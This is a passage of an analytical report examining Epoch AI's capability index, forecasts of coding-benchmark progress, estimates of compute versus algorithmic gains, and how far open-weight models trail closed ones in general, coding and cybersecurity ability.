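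Epoch AI agrees that single index values mean nothing on their own. But its explanation of the index assumes a linear scale, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a steeper slope means faster progress. That restates the assumption Lewis disputes. The "almost twice as fast" claim depends on the distances between models, which are much less certain than their order.

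### Forecasts from the index

The main forecast by Ho and colleagues assumes that the record score will keep rising in a straight line. They found that it had risen by 0.55 units a year since 2023, or about 13 points a year on the current index. The units come from an older scale, on which the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At that rate, the record would reach 4.4 units, or about 192 points, in October 2028.

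They translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks, because their formula turns 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours. That many hours is close to a year of work at 40 hours a week.

The forecast has held up so far. Growth of thirteen points a year from GPT-5's score would reach about 161 in June 2026, and Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5, released that month, at 162.5. No model it had scored by mid-August did better. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to data that included the sparse scores from 2019 to 2022. That line rose by only 0.42 units a year and would have reached about 158, so including the earlier scores made the forecast less accurate.

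The method did less well when Epoch AI tested it by forecasting from September 2024 as if later results were unknown. The forecast was too low for the following year, when every record-setting model was a reasoning model. Epoch AI calls the error slight and notes that it deliberately chose the least favourable starting date. The error would have been large for anyone who relied on the pace from before April 2024, which accounts for less than half of the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

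### Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Predictions of a benchmark score avoid the dispute over units, since percentages can be compared directly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was then about 70%, and Epoch concluded that the benchmark was on track to be solved in 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in September 2026, so the forecast was right.

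The forecast may have been right partly for the wrong reason. The curve did not account for the benchmark's faulty tasks, some of which models may have passed from memory. The same method predicts that RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people about eight hours each, will be solved in 2027.

In February 2025, researchers outside Epoch had made a more precise forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users choosing the better of two answers, and then estimated the benchmark score that usually goes with a given rating. They made one forecast for models in a simple scaffold and another for the best scaffolds available.

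| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best scaffolds, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Best scaffolds, date of reaching 90% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | By September 2026 |
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 66% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Epoch's old setup, 95 tasks); 74% (GPT-5.2, Epoch's new setup) |

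The forecast for the best scaffolds, made almost a year ahead, was about six points too high. That is a good result for such a long forecast, since the typical error in the researchers' back-tests was 9.5 points, and some of those covered only two months. The predicted date for reaching 90% was at most six months early.

The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, already passed 54% of the 95 tasks in Epoch's runs. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might be too conservative. They also expected the best scaffolds to stay 33 percentage points ahead of a simple one. By the end of 2025 the lead was probably less than half that, because newer models depended much less on the software around them.

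## What training compute explains, and how far open models trail

A forecast that extends a trend over time leaves out the trend's causes. One cause is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In 2024 David Owen studied for Epoch how well compute predicts benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues cite his study for the claims that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of the curve.

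### Separating compute from better algorithms

Developers improved their algorithms while they were also buying more compute, so a plot of capability against compute can't show which of the two deserves the credit. Ho and colleagues separate them with a second formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The number k determines how much capability a model gains when its compute grows by a given factor. The term b covers everything else and stands for better algorithms and data.

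To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. These models should share the same b, so any difference in capability should come from compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Ho and colleagues then subtract k × ln(compute) from the capability of each record-setting model to find its b, and measure how fast b rises from year to year. They leave out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the formula would miss the compute used to train the larger model.

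With this k, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, which is about nine points on the current index. The record was rising by 0.55 units a year, so this gain equals about eight months of progress. b rose by 0.297 units a year, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that better algorithms and data accounted for a little over half of the yearly rise. Training compute would have had to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year to account for the rest.

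On WeirdML, the nine points gained from ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 68%, but a weaker model's score only from 5% to about 10%. On a very hard coding benchmark, ten times the compute could therefore appear to make almost no difference, which is the difficulty Owen described.

### Why the range runs from 1 to 50

The sixfold figure is an average over families that disagree with one another.

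| Family used to estimate k | k | Value of ten times the compute, in months of the 0.55-unit trend | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 10 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6 | 20× (7–50) |

The range runs from no algorithmic improvement at all to enough that a developer could match last year's model with a fiftieth of the compute. A low k raises the estimate because if compute does little for capability, more of the progress must come from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four- or fivefold.

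These estimates apply a slope from 12 Meta models to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose training recipes may benefit more or less from extra compute. The result also depends on which models are used to track b. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

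The formula also treats k as fixed, which may be wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave like this, part of what the formula attributes to algorithms appears only when developers also scale up compute, and the split into halves no longer holds. The experiment used tiny models, though, so applying it to frontier models means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude.

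Ho's best guess in that article is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thinks much of the gain comes from better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives higher estimates, with a mean of about 60-fold, a median of 16-fold and a forecast of 20-fold for the coming year. A reader who replied to it traced the result mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with much less.

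For coding, missing data are a bigger problem than the spread. The formula needs a compute figure for every model, and the companies behind the best coding models rarely publish one. In data released in May 2026, Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "likely" and the figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and gives none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-5 also fits the formula badly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher, and under the formula b must account for the whole increase. Much of the recent improvement in coding agents comes from post-training, but Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

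None of these estimates is specific to coding. Both k and b describe general capability, and a model's programming ability could respond to compute quite differently without changing the numbers above.

### Three estimates of the open-model lag

The same arithmetic roughly predicts how far open-weight models should trail closed ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model runs only on services its developer controls. Epoch AI estimates that the leading open models of late 2025 took 4 to 5 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms should stay about eight months behind.

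Epoch recently measured a lag of about half that. Developers of open models may get more out of their compute, for instance by distilling closed models. The k from Meta's models may also be too high. But some of the difference comes from how Epoch measures the lag.

Epoch's first estimate of the lag was much longer. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch's finding that the best open models were about a year behind. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

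By October 2025, Epoch AI had a capabilities index, which it used to estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding). For each level of the index, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one, then averaged over all the levels that both had reached. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of four months, using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model had scored higher. It then averaged the time between that date and the day in question.

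| Published | Period | Lag | Gap on the index | What Epoch averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Up to 2024 | About a year | – | – |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) | 7 points (0–14) | Levels of the index |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7–11) | Days |

Much of the apparent fall in the gap from a year to three months comes from a change in how it was measured. For example, Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 but only a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Its index score of 128 was not significantly below Claude's 130, so Epoch AI counts the gap as closed that summer, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The October 2025 average still includes the 14 months it took an open model to match GPT-4, but it gives that stretch of the index no more weight than any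 other.

That average also leaves out levels that no open model had reached by October 2025, so unfinished waits could not raise it, however long they had lasted.

The rise from three months to four is even weaker evidence about the models, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the two figures average different things over different periods.

### Why eight points came out as four months

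The frontier was rising by about 15 points a year, so an eight-point gap should take more than six months to close. Epoch reports a lag of four months because it uses different rules to measure the gap in points and the gap in months.

The gap in points is the difference between two scores. To measure the gap in months, Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This favors open models, because one can count as having caught up even when the closed model is probably better.

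Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in just one resample in 20, Epoch would treat the two as level under its rule and measure the lag from a later model, which would make it shorter.

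When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, which agrees with the arithmetic. The October 2025 figures have the same mismatch, since seven points at the pace of those years also come to about six months. Six months is the better estimate of how old a closed model has to be before an open one is likely to match it. The four-month figure measures only how recently the closed lead became too large to attribute to chance.

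Under the lenient rule, an open model with few benchmark results can more easily count as having caught up, because its interval is wide.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies that develop closed models also do not always release their best ones, and the unreleased models never get an index score.

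### The lag in coding

*Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but none of them is for software engineering. Epoch could calculate one from its software engineering index. The index is rescaled in a way that makes it useless for long-run trends, but the rescaling shifts open and closed models alike, so it would not change when a closed model first reached a given score.

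Open models may trail further in coding than in general ability. Anthropic's models usually score higher in software engineering than overall, and in September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led the software engineering index with 167, against a general score of 164, according to Epoch AI. Unless open models are also stronger in coding than overall, the general gap understates the gap in coding.

WeirdML, a set of 19 machine-learning tasks, gives more direct evidence. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports WeirdML results for all the major models its authors could find, back to GPT-4. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, raised the closed-model record well above the open one. Eleven months later no open model had caught up, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had all released strong ones.

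On the general index, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025 scored 139.6 in the data that Epoch AI published in October 2025, five points above o1-preview and only one below the full o1. The open model had roughly matched o1 on the index but still trailed at writing working machine-learning code. WeirdML is a single benchmark with few open models near the top, and its authors call their conclusions tentative.

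SWE-bench Verified can't establish how far open models trail, because the lag depends on which score is used for DeepSeek's R1-0528. Epoch's score of 33% puts it level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 11 months earlier. DeepSeek's own score of 57.6% puts it close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier.

A broader comparison from 2026 covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with nearly all the scores taken from Epoch's Hub. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same one. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

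If the private results are right, public benchmarks miss almost half of the gap. But the private results may exaggerate it. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they use outside companies to host the open models. Faulty hosting can make a model perform worse, and it is hard to rule out. Public and private benchmarks also test different skills. All the benchmarks classed as reasoning, where open models lagged furthest, were private, so some of the difference may come from the skills tested rather than from whether the questions were public.

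The comparison has too few results to give a separate figure for coding. Its private tests include two measures of programming, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, and for each of these a single organisation runs every model. Its public coding tests, Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), rely partly on results that outsiders submitted using varying setups. The private tests, which show the longer lag, therefore also have the cleaner data for coding, so Epoch's four-month estimate looks optimistic.

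### Cybersecurity for comparison

Cybersecurity is the closest field to programming for which Epoch has published how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models in October 2026 on an index that adds 34 security benchmarks to the general set. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched the highest score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

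This lag looks longer than the four months for general ability, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, an earlier model from June 2026. CAISI rated it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It is not yet clear that open models lag more in security than elsewhere.

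Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks, a lag of four months. On long exercises, where a model has to carry out an extended attack, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. Coding benchmarks are moving towards longer tasks too. If open models also trail by more on longer coding tasks, tests built from short repairs will make them look closer to the frontier than they are.
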